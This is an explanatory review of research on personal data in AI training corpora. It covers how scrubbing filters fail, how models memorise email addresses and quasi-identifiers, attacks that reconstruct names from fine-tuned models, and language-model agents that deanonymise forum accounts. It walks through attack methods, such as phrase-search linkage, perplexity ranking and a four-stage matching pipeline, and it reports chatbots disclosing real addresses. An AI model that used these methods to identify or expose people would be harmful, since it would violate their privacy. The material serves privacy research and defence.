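The researchers' most careful count was of résumés and cover letters. A keyword search returned 3,634 downloadable images, and 805 of these showed legible documents that were not obviously fake. For 168 of them, the researchers found a public profile or news report with the same name and at least three other matching details, such as a job title or graduation year. From this they estimated that the full collection contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. Physical addresses appeared in 112 of the 168 documents, and some documents mentioned the person's disability, religion or children's birth dates.

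This is about one confirmed résumé per 76,000 images, so the total is large mainly because CommonPool is enormous. The total is probably an undercount, because the keywords would miss some résumés and some real people have no public profile.

To test the face filter, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images and looked at 1,445 in which it found a face and CommonPool's software did not. People were visible in 854 of them. At that rate, the full collection would contain at least 100 million images with faces that the default settings do not blur. Most of these faces were under 400 square pixels and would be hard to recognise.

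Blurring also leaves the caption and the data attached to the photo unchanged. In the sample, 142 items included a person's full name together with their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, though some of these people were celebrities or religious leaders. About 102,000 images had location tags, and in a subsample, 28.6% of these tags contained exact coordinates.

A text filter like Dolma's would have removed some contact details from the captions but none from the résumés, because the résumés' words were part of the images. This problem is less common in corpora made from ordinary web pages, but it matters when builders convert scanned documents into text, as Dolma 3's builders did with PDFs.

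### The radiologist's post

The beekeeping radiologist's forum post would pass through every web filter in the table unchanged. If she added her email address and signed the post "Helen", Dolma's filter would replace the address but leave the signature and everything else she wrote about herself.

Other filters might drop the post because of its length, its popularity or the forum owner's settings, regardless of how easily it identifies her. Dolma excludes Reddit comments that had fewer than 500 characters or fewer than three votes. Apertus's training data excludes pages from sites that were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, even if a crawler had collected the pages years earlier. This exclusion cut the English text by about 8%.

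### Finding the original page from a phrase

Someone who has the scrubbed post can try to find the original page, which may show the poster's username, her other posts and the email address that the filter replaced. The simplest way is to search the web for a distinctive phrase from the post. Lison and Anderson (2025) study this method and propose a defence in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*.

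Let *D* be the collection of original documents and *S* the phrases that the attacker takes from the scrubbed text. The search returns every original that contains all of them:

*D*(*S*) = {*d* in *D* : every phrase in *S* occurs in *d*}

The attack succeeds if this set has fewer than *k* documents. With *k* = 2, only one document matches.

An ordinary phrase can be unique to one document. Lison and Anderson indexed 13,759 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and found that 93% of the distinct eight-word phrases appeared in only one judgment. Common phrases can also identify a document when combined, just as the radiologist's job and hobby do. Thousands of pages may contain "on call this weekend" and thousands more "lost two hives", but perhaps only one contains both.

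The defence first indexes which originals contain each phrase of up to eight words. For each scrubbed document, the software lists the phrases that appear in fewer than *k* originals, and can also check combinations of up to three phrases. A language model rewrites the listed phrases, or replaces them with placeholders if it cannot reword them. The software checks the new text and repeats the process until no listed phrases remain or the model can make no more progress.

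Lison and Anderson tested this on 252 judgments and 250 Wikipedia biographies, after Presidio removed the identifiers it found. The table shows how many of the phrases and combinations that pointed to a single original remained after rewriting. The similarity score compares the meaning before and after rewriting, and 1 means no change.

| Method | Judgments: single phrases left | Judgments: with combinations | Similarity | Biographies: with combinations | Similarity |
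|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model rewrites freely | 59.7% | 69.5% | 0.974 | 55.3% | 0.989 |
| Synonyms chosen by rules | 34.8% | 61.5% | 0.992 | 35.5% | 0.952 |
| Model rewrites listed phrases | 0.1% | 43.2% | 0.987 | 34.6% | 0.841 |
| Model rewrites listed phrases and combinations | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.959 | 0.3% | 0.733 |

Asking a model to paraphrase a document is a poor defence because it leaves more than half of the revealing phrases in place. Giving the model a list of those phrases works much better. The biographies lost more of their meaning because many of their rare phrases were names or other specific terms that are hard to reword. A forum post full of personal details might well have the same problem.

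The percentages also slightly overstate how strong the defence is. An attacker needs only one surviving phrase, so the number of documents with none left would be more useful.

An attacker can still match a rewritten document to its original by comparing meanings instead of words. Software can convert each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, then find the original with the most similar list. In the experiments, the correct original ranked first in the vast majority of cases, even after many rounds of rewriting. When Lison and Anderson deleted words from judgments instead of rewriting them, they had to remove about half the words before this matching failed, which left the text barely readable.

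They consider this attack less urgent because it requires the full text of the originals, which an attacker is unlikely to have. That assumption is reasonable for hospital notes, but most of these corpora come from Common Crawl, a public archive where an attacker can also get the original web pages.

The defence would also need a great deal of computing time for a corpus of web pages. Checking combinations took an average of 52.6 seconds per document on one graphics processor. At that speed, Dolma 3's 9.7 billion web pages would take about 16,000 years of processor time, and a larger index would probably slow it further. Builders do rewrite some training text. Gold and colleagues had a language model rewrite 84 billion tokens in the style of textbooks and blogs, but they did this to improve the text's quality and did not target rare phrases.

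If the forum has closed and no archive has kept the page, the attacker will find nothing. Otherwise, even someone who has never seen the corpus could use this method if a model trained on it reproduces a distinctive phrase word for word. Searching for that phrase could lead to the original page, where the email address is still visible.

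## Personal details that pretrained models memorise

A model pretrained on the radiologist's whole post will not necessarily retain any of it. Researchers have mostly measured retention of email addresses and phone numbers. There is less evidence on quasi-identifiers, and the best of it comes from experiments in which researchers added biographies of invented people to the training text.

### Completing a passage

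The standard test needs a model whose training text is public. A researcher finds a detail in that text and prompts the model with the tokens just before it. The model continues the text by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same output. If the output contains the exact detail, the researcher counts that detail as memorised.

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce passages from its training text, including some that contained people's contact details. This showed that memorisation could expose personal information, but not how often.

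Subramani and colleagues measured how often pretrained models reproduce personal details from their training text. They had confirmed by hand 483 real email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers in the Pile. They then gave up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each detail to six Pythia models, a family of open models trained on the Pile. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly, or about 66. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7%, or about 13.

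| Detail | Tested | 160 million | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 214 | 5 (2.3%) | 27 (12.6%) | 42 (19.6%) | 42 (19.6%) |
| IP addresses | 127 | 6 (4.7%) | 10 (7.9%) | 18 (14.2%) | 18 (14.2%) |
| Phone numbers | 61 | 1 (1.6%) | 2 (3.3%) | 1 (1.6%) | 2 (3.3%) |
| Phone numbers with +1 | 81 | 1 (1.2%) | 1 (1.2%) | 1 (1.2%) | 4 (4.9%) |

Larger models reproduced more email and IP addresses, although the rates stopped rising at 2.8 billion parameters. The models reproduced too few phone numbers to show any trend. Phone numbers may be harder to memorise because their digits are close to random, whereas email addresses often contain names and ordinary words. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, saw a similar difference when they trained three newer models further on invented medical notes. All three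 showed clear signs of memorising email addresses, but largely no signs of memorising phone numbers or patient IDs. The Pythia models did, however, reproduce the area code about five times as often as the whole phone number, and an area code can show roughly where someone lives.

Subramani and colleagues also tried shorter prompts, but for these they give an average similarity score instead of a count of exact matches:

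similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to correct the output) / (length of the real detail)

The score rose with prompt length, and the largest model still averaged 0.34 with only ten tokens. That average doesn't show how many people's details a short prompt would expose, because an output naming the wrong person can score even higher. If the real address were helen.marsh@example.org and the model produced peter.jones@example.org, for example, the score would be 0.65.

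These results are for listed identifiers, which a filter could have removed, and for open models from 2023 that are much smaller than today's chatbots. The 19.6% figure can't be generalised to all the email addresses in the Pile, because the sample drew on five kinds of source separately and does not reflect their real proportions. The test also supplies the exact words that came before the detail, and an attacker who has those words usually already has the page containing the detail.

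### Clues in the prompt

A model can also guess a personal detail from the preceding words without having memorised it. If a page says "Contact Helen Marsh at", a model that has never seen her email address might still guess it from her name. A phone number may come straight after a fax number that differs only in the last digit.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested how much of the apparent leakage comes from such clues. They collected email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from mC4, a public corpus, and prompted three models trained on it with the 100 tokens before each one. For every prompt they calculated

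overlap = (longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the detail) / (length of the detail)

An overlap of 0.9 means that nine-tenths of the detail is already in the prompt as one unbroken string. For an email address, the overlap is the average of the scores for the parts before and after the @ sign, weighted by their length.

| Largest model, 13 billion parameters | Reproduced exactly | Average overlap when reproduced | Average overlap otherwise |
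|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 527 (1.08%) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Phone numbers | 118 (0.23%) | 0.85 | 0.18 |

The rates were low, and nearly all the successes came from prompts that contained most of the answer. When Luo and colleagues kept only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the rate for email addresses fell almost to zero.

Their best evidence is a comparison with 16,826 samples whose email addresses were not in the training text. At each level of overlap, the model reproduced these details about as often as those it had trained on. If most of the successes had come from memorisation, the model should have done better on the details it had seen.

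They also asked the model for a person's email address without giving it the original page text. Three wordings included only the person's name, and three also included the phone number. Across all six wordings and all the languages, the model gave the correct address 172 times, or 0.06% of the time. Of these addresses, 143 were Gmail addresses, usually built from the person's name, which anyone could have guessed without a model.

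So an exact match does not prove memorisation. Subramani and colleagues did not compare their results with unseen details, so an unknown share of their 13.6% may come from clues. Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J, another model trained on the Pile, on the Enron emails in that corpus. GPT-J reproduced 333 addresses, or 0.95%, far below Pythia's 19.6%. But the two samples differ, and the Enron addresses may occur less often in the Pile than those in the Pythia test.

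The argument is weaker evidence that models memorise almost no personal details. In the GPT-J test, the average overlap was 0.77 for reproduced addresses and 0.55 for the rest, a much smaller gap than in the table, so clues explain less of that result. The 13-billion-parameter model also reproduced an English phone number that shared only a fifth of its digits with the prompt. Such cases are rare, but they could be genuine memories, and a low average does not protect the person whose number is reproduced. Luo and colleagues did not sort their results by how often each detail occurred in the training text, so an average over mostly rare details could hide strong memorisation of repeated ones. They also stopped every output after 15 tokens, which may have cut off some long addresses.

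In another test, they asked the models to list phone numbers, using a prompt that named no one. Of the numbers the largest model produced, 2,074 (0.28%) were real. The prompt contained no clues that could explain these matches. But an invented number can match a real one by chance, and without an estimate of how often that happens, we can't tell how many the model memorised.

The overlap measure would also work badly for quasi-identifiers. The words "reads X-rays at the county hospital" share almost no characters with "radiologist", but they make the job easy to guess. To separate memory from inference for such details, researchers need to know what the model would have guessed without the training text.

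### Planted biographies

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) wrote part of the training text themselves. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each model, they trained a second version on the same text with extra passages inserted. They randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The passages that were never inserted show how well a model can guess, and any improvement with more copies must come from training on them.

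Some of the passages were biographies of invented people, each with a name, nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and long random ID. Most of these details are quasi-identifiers, so the biographies provide the closest evidence on the details that scrubbing leaves behind. Wei and colleagues tried to recover one fact at a time by having the model complete a sentence or by checking which of about ten possible answers the model gave the highest probability.

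The results depended heavily on how much the attacker already knew. When the prompt contained the rest of the biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus recovered the missing fact almost every time after 16 copies. It did much worse when the prompt contained only the name. This limits the danger, because an attacker who can supply most of a biography has less to learn from the model.

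Some kinds of fact were also easier to recover than others. When the prompt gave only the name and nationality, the models could pick out most facts almost perfectly if the biography had appeared often enough, but they still got under 50% of occupations right. Email addresses were easy to recover with every kind of prompt. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong addresses closely resembled the right one, so clues in the person's name would have helped little. The models produced the random ID when the prompt contained the text before it, but not when it contained only the name. Models without the inserted biographies could often guess nationality from a name, which is inference rather than memory.

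With the same number of copies, the model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than the one trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how frequent a detail is relative to the size of the corpus. If only that ratio mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would be equivalent to 2,400 copies in the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3, and a forum post that appears once would be very unlikely to leave a recoverable trace. But larger models memorise after fewer copies, and nobody has tested whether the ratio still predicts memorisation at that scale.

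Memorisation also depended on when text appeared in training. In the smaller models, biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training were forgotten by the end, while those in the last quarter were easier to extract than passages spread over the whole run. Wei and colleagues suggest placing sensitive text early, but developers would first have to identify that text, and could then delete it instead.

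People rarely repeat themselves word for word, but models can also learn facts from reworded text. Wei and colleagues trained another model on paraphrased biographies, and it still learned the facts. At high repetition, the larger model trained on paraphrases was better at recovering facts from a name alone than the one trained on identical copies. Ntumba (2026), in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, describes a related finding from Imperial College London that a copy with 10% of its text changed had 60 to 80% of the effect of an exact copy on memorisation. Software that removes only exact duplicates would miss such copies. If the radiologist mentions her job and her hives in fifty different posts, the effect could be closer to that of fifty copies than of one.

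But her posts do not contain her name, so asking a model about Helen Marsh would not produce them. The closest part of Hubble to her situation used chats between people playing invented characters. Each chat appeared under a random username, and the training text never included the character's description. For example, one character was a dancer who disliked country music, and mentioned both in conversation.

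When matching a username to one of ten descriptions, the models were close to random guessing. When matching a description to one of ten usernames, they were right at most 34% of the time, against 10% by chance. That result required the larger model, the smaller corpus and 64 copies of the chat. So a model can connect a description to an account even when the two never appear together in its training text, but only weakly. An attacker looking for the radiologist would probably have thousands of usernames to choose from, and the training text would probably contain far fewer than 64 copies of each post.

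Wei and colleagues describe all their results as lower bounds because better prompts might recover more. However, the biographies put every fact next to a full name in short, regular sentences, which are probably easier to learn from than a rambling forum post.

### GPT-4o and 303 ordinary people

Few researchers have tested quasi-identifiers on commercial models, whose training text is secret. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, asked 303 residents of the European Union to test what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, associated with their names. Each participant chose three details from a list of fifty and entered the true answers. The software asked the model to complete sentences such as "Helen Marsh's occupation is ra". Each sentence ended with either the first two letters of the true answer or one of twenty random pairs of letters. The participants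 judged whether the model's top answer was right.

| Detail | Participants who chose it | Top answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% |

The details at the top have few possible values, and a name often strongly suggests a person's sex or native language. Accuracy across all details was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their background and 28.4% for those who thought it did not.

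Staufer and Morehouse argue that the model did more than pick the most common answer, because it was also fairly accurate for less common traits such as blue eyes. But one of the prompts for a person with blue eyes ended in "bl", which suggests "blue" for anyone. They adjusted for the model's answers about an unnamed person, though this may not have fully removed the effect of this hint.

The low figures are more informative. Thirty people tested their occupation, and GPT-4o got only two right, even though the prompts included the first two letters and 25 of the people said their occupation was available online. This is some evidence that the model had not learned to connect ordinary people's names with their jobs, although the sample is small and many of the people probably share a name with someone else.

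Results were different for famous people. Staufer and Morehouse also tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Grok-3, on 100 public figures, and the commercial models' answers about religion, party membership and sexual orientation were often more than 80% correct. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) studied 200 people and 15 models, and found that models memorised more facts about people with a greater presence on the web, and that larger models memorised more. The effect of web presence fits the effect of repetition in Hubble, since thousands of pages may repeat a politician's religion.

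*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model answers correctly about an ordinary person, it may have memorised a record, combined several indirect details, inferred the answer from the name, or relied on what is common in the population. A correct full date of birth is better evidence of memorisation than a correct eye colour, because a random guess at the date would be right less than once in 35,000 attempts.

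There seems to be no published test of how well the commercial models of late 2026 memorise quasi-identifiers about ordinary people. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude leak personal data* (2026) reports on an MIT Technology Review investigation in which chatbots gave out real phone numbers and home addresses. These disclosures can harm people, but they are weak evidence of memorisation because a chatbot with web search may have found the details online.

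## Training on scrubbed text: what still leaks

If scrubbing removes every mention of a name from training text, a model can hardly learn the name from that text. But it can still learn the surrounding details, which scrubbing seems to do little to prevent. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model further on a smaller collection of text, such as a company's emails or a hospital's records.

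### Three ways to recover a name

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on European court judgments, Enron emails and reviews of healthcare providers. For some models, they first used detection software to replace 21 kinds of detail, including names, with a placeholder. They trained others with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model.

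An attacker who has only the model can try extraction, which means having the model generate a large amount of text (about four million tokens in this experiment) and collecting the names that appear in it.

If he also has the scrubbed text, he can try reconstruction, which means filling the gap in a sentence such as "[NAME] keeps eleven hives and came in after two stings". He has the model continue the sentence from the words before the gap until he has up to 64 possible names. He then puts each name into the gap and picks the one that gives the whole sentence the lowest perplexity:

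perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gives to the first token, and so on. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Because this attack uses the words after the gap, it recovered 18% of names in the court judgments, compared with 6% when the model only continued the sentence.

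In the attack that Lukas and colleagues call inference, the attacker also has a list of 100 names that includes the right one, and only has to choose from it. The table gives the results for the large version of GPT-2 on the court judgments, excluding names that the model could already produce before fine-tuning.

| Test | No protection | Differential privacy | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
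| Extraction: share of names found | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Reconstruction: correct name | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Inference from 100 names: correct name | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Recognising a training sentence (AUC, chance is 50) | 96 | 50 | 82 | 50 |

Scrubbing appears to stop all three attacks on the names it removes. The zeros show that a model rarely reveals those names, and random guessing would also pick the right name from a list of 100 about 1% of the time. The results don't show how often a model reveals names that scrubbing missed, because Lukas and colleagues used the same software to scrub the text and to find names when scoring the attacks. If the software failed to recognise an unusual surname, the surname stayed in the training text, and the scoring would probably have missed it in the model's output too. The test could mainly detect names that the software had removed in one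 place and missed in another. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that scrubbing cannot fully prevent leakage.

The last row of the table is more informative about the text that scrubbing leaves behind. The attacker has a complete sentence and tries to tell whether the model trained on it. He succeeded far more often than chance against the model trained on scrubbed text, so that model must have retained something about the rest of the sentence. Differential privacy reduced the attack's success rate to chance, but it protected names slightly less well than scrubbing did.

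### A rare drug in a scrubbed record

Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns a rare detail that scrubbing leaves behind in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-20b, on 5,000 invented patient records and 100 extra ones. Each extra record ended with a made-up drug, such as "Mabsartinib", that appeared in no other patient's record. They included the extra records 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times.

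For one version of each model, the researchers replaced names, addresses and other listed identifiers in the training text with placeholders. The scrubber left drug names in place because a drug is not a listed identifier. The researchers then measured how much probability the models gave to the right drug, either after the preceding part of the record or in answer to a question about the patient.

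Models trained on the scrubbed records generally predicted the drugs about as well as models trained on the originals, and predicted them very well when there were many copies. Zhao and colleagues conclude that removing direct identifiers gives little protection against this kind of leak.

Their test measures whether the model learned the drug's name, not whether an attacker could connect the drug to a patient. A model that had learned the name without connecting it to anyone could score well even on the questions that named the patient, because those questions also gave the drug's first letter. If scrubbing worked properly, an attacker who got "Mabsartinib" out of the model would still need another source to find out who takes it, as with the radiologist's hives.

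The scrubbing may also have left some patients' names in the training text. Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which found only about a third of the identifiers in Burkin's tests on clinical notes. Zhao's records were much more regular than real notes, however, so the filter may have worked better on them.

### How one person's address exposes another's

Scrubbing can also affect people whose details it misses. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that adding or removing some people's email addresses changes which other addresses a model reveals.

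Researchers inserted real addresses from the Enron emails into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. To attack the model, they gave it 25,000 short prompts from random web pages and searched its output for addresses from the training text.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained ten models. The first model's text contained 10% of the addresses, the next contained those and another 10%, and so on up to 100%. When the models chose randomly among the most likely next tokens, the attack found 57 addresses in the model trained on half of them and 283 in the model trained on all of them. Doubling the number of addresses led to about five times as many leaks. Adding other people's addresses also made those in the first 10% easier to extract, by a factor of up to about 7.5.

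Borkar and colleagues think that overlapping text explains much of this. They noticed that a model sometimes began to output an email address long after training on it, once it had trained on other text containing similar names. For example, later mentions of other people called John might help it produce john.mccarthy@gmail.com. They took 177 addresses that had surfaced late like this, removed the later text containing the same names, and repeated that part of the training. All but 10 of the addresses stopped appearing.

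This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of the addresses would probably have disappeared anyway. When Borkar and colleagues repeated the training for four such addresses with different text, without removing any names, the addresses surfaced in only 36% of the attempts. The fairer comparison is between that 36% and the 6% that still surfaced after the names were removed. The gap still suggests that overlap matters, though four addresses are a small sample.

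The second experiment imitated deletion requests. The researchers extracted as many addresses as they could, deleted those from the training text, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the attack with the same prompts. The new model revealed addresses that the old one had not. They had to do this four times before the attack found nothing. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Chance differences between training runs do not fully explain the effect, because models retrained without deletions revealed fewer new addresses.

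The newly exposed addresses had low perplexity in the first model, so that model was already close to revealing them. Low perplexity helps predict who is at risk, but it does not explain why deleting one person's address makes another's easier to extract.

If adding addresses exposes existing ones, as in the first experiment, then removing most addresses should make the rest safer on average. But the second experiment shows that a few of the remaining people can become more exposed, even if the total number of leaks falls. A scrubber that finds 99% of addresses probably protects most of the other 1% too, but not necessarily all of them. Borkar and colleagues tested only email addresses, so it is unclear whether the same is true of jobs or illnesses.

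### Chats with a medical assistant

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Supervised Finetuned Models*, studied models that companies fine-tune on conversations with their users. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit and had a language model extend them into chats. Invented users in these chats asked for help with tasks such as writing to their doctor, and the assistant's replies included the user's email address, city or date of birth.

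The attacker in this study knows the user's name and wants one of the other details. He can see the probabilities that the fine-tuned model gives to each token, so he can search through many possible answers and rank them. For cities and dates of birth, the ranking also corrects for answers that are likely for anyone:

score = log P(answer | prompt about this person) − log P(answer | general prompt)

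Without the second term, common dates such as 1 January would rank near the top for everybody. The table shows how often the right answer was among the attacker's top 50 guesses, using Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the unscrubbed medical chats.

| What the attacker has | Email address | City | Date of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and the chat with identifiers removed | 20.0% | 17.5% | 3.0% |
| Name and a summary of the symptoms | 21.0% | 18.1% | 0.9% |
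| Name only | 19.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |

These rates count a success if any of 50 guesses is right, and the attacker does not know which guess that is. Some of the email addresses are also easy to guess from the name. In an earlier version of the study, which allowed 100 guesses, a different model produced 5.3% of the addresses from the name alone before fine-tuning and 14.7% afterwards, so roughly a third of its success did not depend on the training chats.

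That earlier version also tested the opposite attack, in which the attacker knows someone's symptoms and wants the name. This attack, which is closer to the radiologist's situation, hardly worked. Given a summary of the medical problem, the right name was among the model's top 100 guesses 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% before fine-tuning. Its first guess was never right. Lukas and colleagues recovered names from court judgments much more successfully, perhaps because judgments repeat the same names in similar sentences, while each invented user appeared in fewer than three chats on average.

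Furukawa and Oprea then scrubbed the chats with Presidio, a program some corpus builders use. It performed almost identically on the medical and legal chats.

| Detail | Share that Presidio masked | Share of masked passages that were personal details |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 100% | 100% |
| Phone numbers | 99% | 99% |
| Names | 100% | 69% |
| Locations | 62% | 56% |
| Dates and times | 100% | 13% |

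Presidio correctly labelled only 53% of locations and masked another 9% under the wrong label, so 38% stayed in the text, including cities that could help identify a patient. It also masked many harmless numbers as dates, including medication doses that a medical assistant needs to learn.

If a model were trained on the scrubbed chats, the attack on email addresses would presumably do about as well as guessing, because Presidio removed all the addresses. The attack on cities would probably also get much weaker, even though many cities remained, because they would no longer appear next to the users' names. But a remaining city would still appear next to the symptoms, and an attacker who obtained both could use them in a linkage attack.

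### Why fine-tuning results may not apply to pretraining

All the attacks above are on fine-tuned models, and there are several reasons why pretrained models might give different results.

Fine-tuning datasets are small, and developers often train on them several times. In the drug experiment, a record that appeared once was one of 7,340, and the model trained on all of them twice. The radiologist's forum post would be one of 9.7 billion web pages in Dolma 3. Fine-tuning also comes at the end of training, and in the Hubble experiments, models retained more of the text they saw late. So fine-tuning experiments probably overstate how easily an attacker could recover a detail that appears once in a pretraining corpus.

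These results may understate the risk for details that appear many times. Lukas and colleagues found that a name with twice as many mentions leaked about twice as often. They contrast this with earlier research by Kandpal and colleagues, who found that leaks rose faster than the number of copies in models trained from scratch. A web corpus may also mention the same person on thousands of pages, and a scrubber would have to find the name on every one.

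The lists of removed identifiers also differ. Lukas and colleagues removed names, but the web filters described earlier keep them. The zeros in the Lukas table therefore don't measure leakage from a model whose builders removed only email addresses and phone numbers from its pretraining text.

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on up to 20 billion tokens of scrubbed news, Wikipedia and web text. They replaced the names of people, places and other entities with numbered placeholders such as PERSON184, but kept dates and numbers. They wanted the models to rely on documents the user supplies instead of remembered facts, and did not test privacy attacks.

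The largest run used a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Without supporting documents, the ordinary version correctly answered 33.8% of the questions in a standard test of factual knowledge, while the version trained on scrubbed text answered 3.7%, even though the software had missed 10 to 13% of the names in the training text.

This result may overstate the protection, because the researchers' method also replaces names in the questions. A model asked where PERSON1 was born has almost no way to answer, whatever it learned in training. An attacker would use the real name, and might do better if the software had missed that name. Cohen and colleagues note that the missed names are more likely to be rare ones, which could be worse for ordinary people than for celebrities. They also point out that a description can identify someone without a name, as in a sentence about the 44th president of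 the world's most powerful country.

### The cost in accuracy

How much scrubbing hurts a model's performance depends on how much text it removes and what the model is for. Dolma's filters changed so few pages that they had no measurable effect. On the court judgments, which contain many names, Lukas and colleagues measured a perplexity of 9 for the unprotected model and 16 for the scrubbed one (lower is better).

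Most of that gap seems to come from the missing names. When Lukas and colleagues also masked the names in the unprotected model's output, its perplexity rose to 14, so training on scrubbed text added only another two points. The loss might be acceptable in a tool that drafts legal summaries, where the lawyer can fill in the names, but it would matter more in an email assistant that is supposed to suggest the right colleague.

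Scrubbing also hurt Cohen and colleagues' models much less on tasks that did not require remembered facts. On a reading test that supplied a passage containing each answer, the scrubbed 1.7-billion-parameter model got 56.7% correct, against 49.8% for the ordinary one. The scrubbed model also did better on commonsense questions. The researchers fine-tuned both models for each test and used placeholders consistently throughout, so a scrubbed model might do worse if users typed ordinary names.

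Placeholders can do more damage if they appear in a model's input but not in its training text. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which software replaced identifiers in questions. In a question about solar eclipses, the software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with location labels, and the model chose the wrong answer.

Replacing identifiers with realistic surrogates may harm the model less than deleting them. Joshi and Smith (2025), in *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, fine-tuned a model on 10,000 Enron emails, in which one address appeared 879 times. They kept the first mention of each address and replaced the others with varied, invented ones. The average number of real addresses the model revealed fell from about 75 to about 12, while perplexity rose by 5.7%. Removing the email headers that contained repeated addresses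 was less effective and raised perplexity by 23.9%. However, they built the invented addresses from common names and domains, so some could belong to other real people.

### Placeholders as learned patterns

A model also learns from the placeholders. If thousands of medical records begin with the same labels for name, address and phone number, the model soon learns to predict those labels. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this uniformity could make the rest of each record easier to learn, including the rare details that scrubbing leaves in. They propose this to explain why gpt-oss-20b ranked slightly worse on their two privacy measures combined when it was trained on scrubbed records than when it was trained on the originals.

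The evidence for this explanation is weak. The scrubbed model did not consistently do worse across Zhao and colleagues' experiments, and they did not test the effect of the placeholders separately. Researchers could test it by training one model on records with placeholders and another on the same records with varied surrogates, then comparing how well each predicts the planted drugs. If the explanation is right, the model trained on surrogates should predict the drugs less well.

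## Linking people across texts with language models

An attacker who has a text can compare it with public sources to identify the writer, without extracting anything from a trained model. Language models can now do most of this comparison.

Older linkage attacks needed data in columns. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to public profiles on the film website IMDb. Each record listed films, ratings and dates, so a program could compare two records and give more weight to rarely rated films. To link a forum post to a person, someone had to read the post, decide which details mattered and search for them by hand. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that this effort protected most anonymous accounts, because skilled investigators spent their time on valuable targets.

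*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Netflix attack with agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. The agents had to find a person's record among 1,000, using a few of that person's ratings with small errors added. With two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56 to 60% for the 2008 method and 53% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all three were right at least 97% of the time. With that much data, the agents had little advantage except that nobody had to design a matching formula for them.

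Ko and colleagues also ran a harder test, on prose. They gave an agent 40 histories from the search logs that AOL released in 2006, and it proposed ten identities that they could corroborate from public sources. They had chosen histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, so this rate of one in four is not typical.

### From posts to a match

Lermen and colleagues developed a method with four stages. First, a language model reads an account's posts and extracts identifying details, such as a job, a region and a hobby. Software then searches for the candidates whose details are most similar in meaning. A more capable model compares the best candidates and picks one, or none. Finally, the attacker ranks the proposed matches by confidence and discards the doubtful ones.

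The search stage makes the attack practical, because comparing 987 people with 89,000 accounts one pair at a time would take almost 88 million comparisons. The method relies mainly on what people say about themselves, whereas older software for identifying authors relied on writing style.

Here, recall is the share of people with a true match whom the attacker identifies correctly, and precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are correct. Suppose an attacker looks for 1,000 people, all of whom have a true match, and makes a guess for 600. If 540 guesses are correct, his precision is 540/600, or 90%, and his recall is 540/1,000, or 54%. If he keeps only the 455 guesses he is most confident in and 450 are correct, precision rises to about 99% and recall falls to 45%.

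### Three tests with known answers

To score the method, Lermen and colleagues needed people whose accounts they could already connect.

| Test | People sought | Candidates | Source of the true answer | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | 89,000 | Users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
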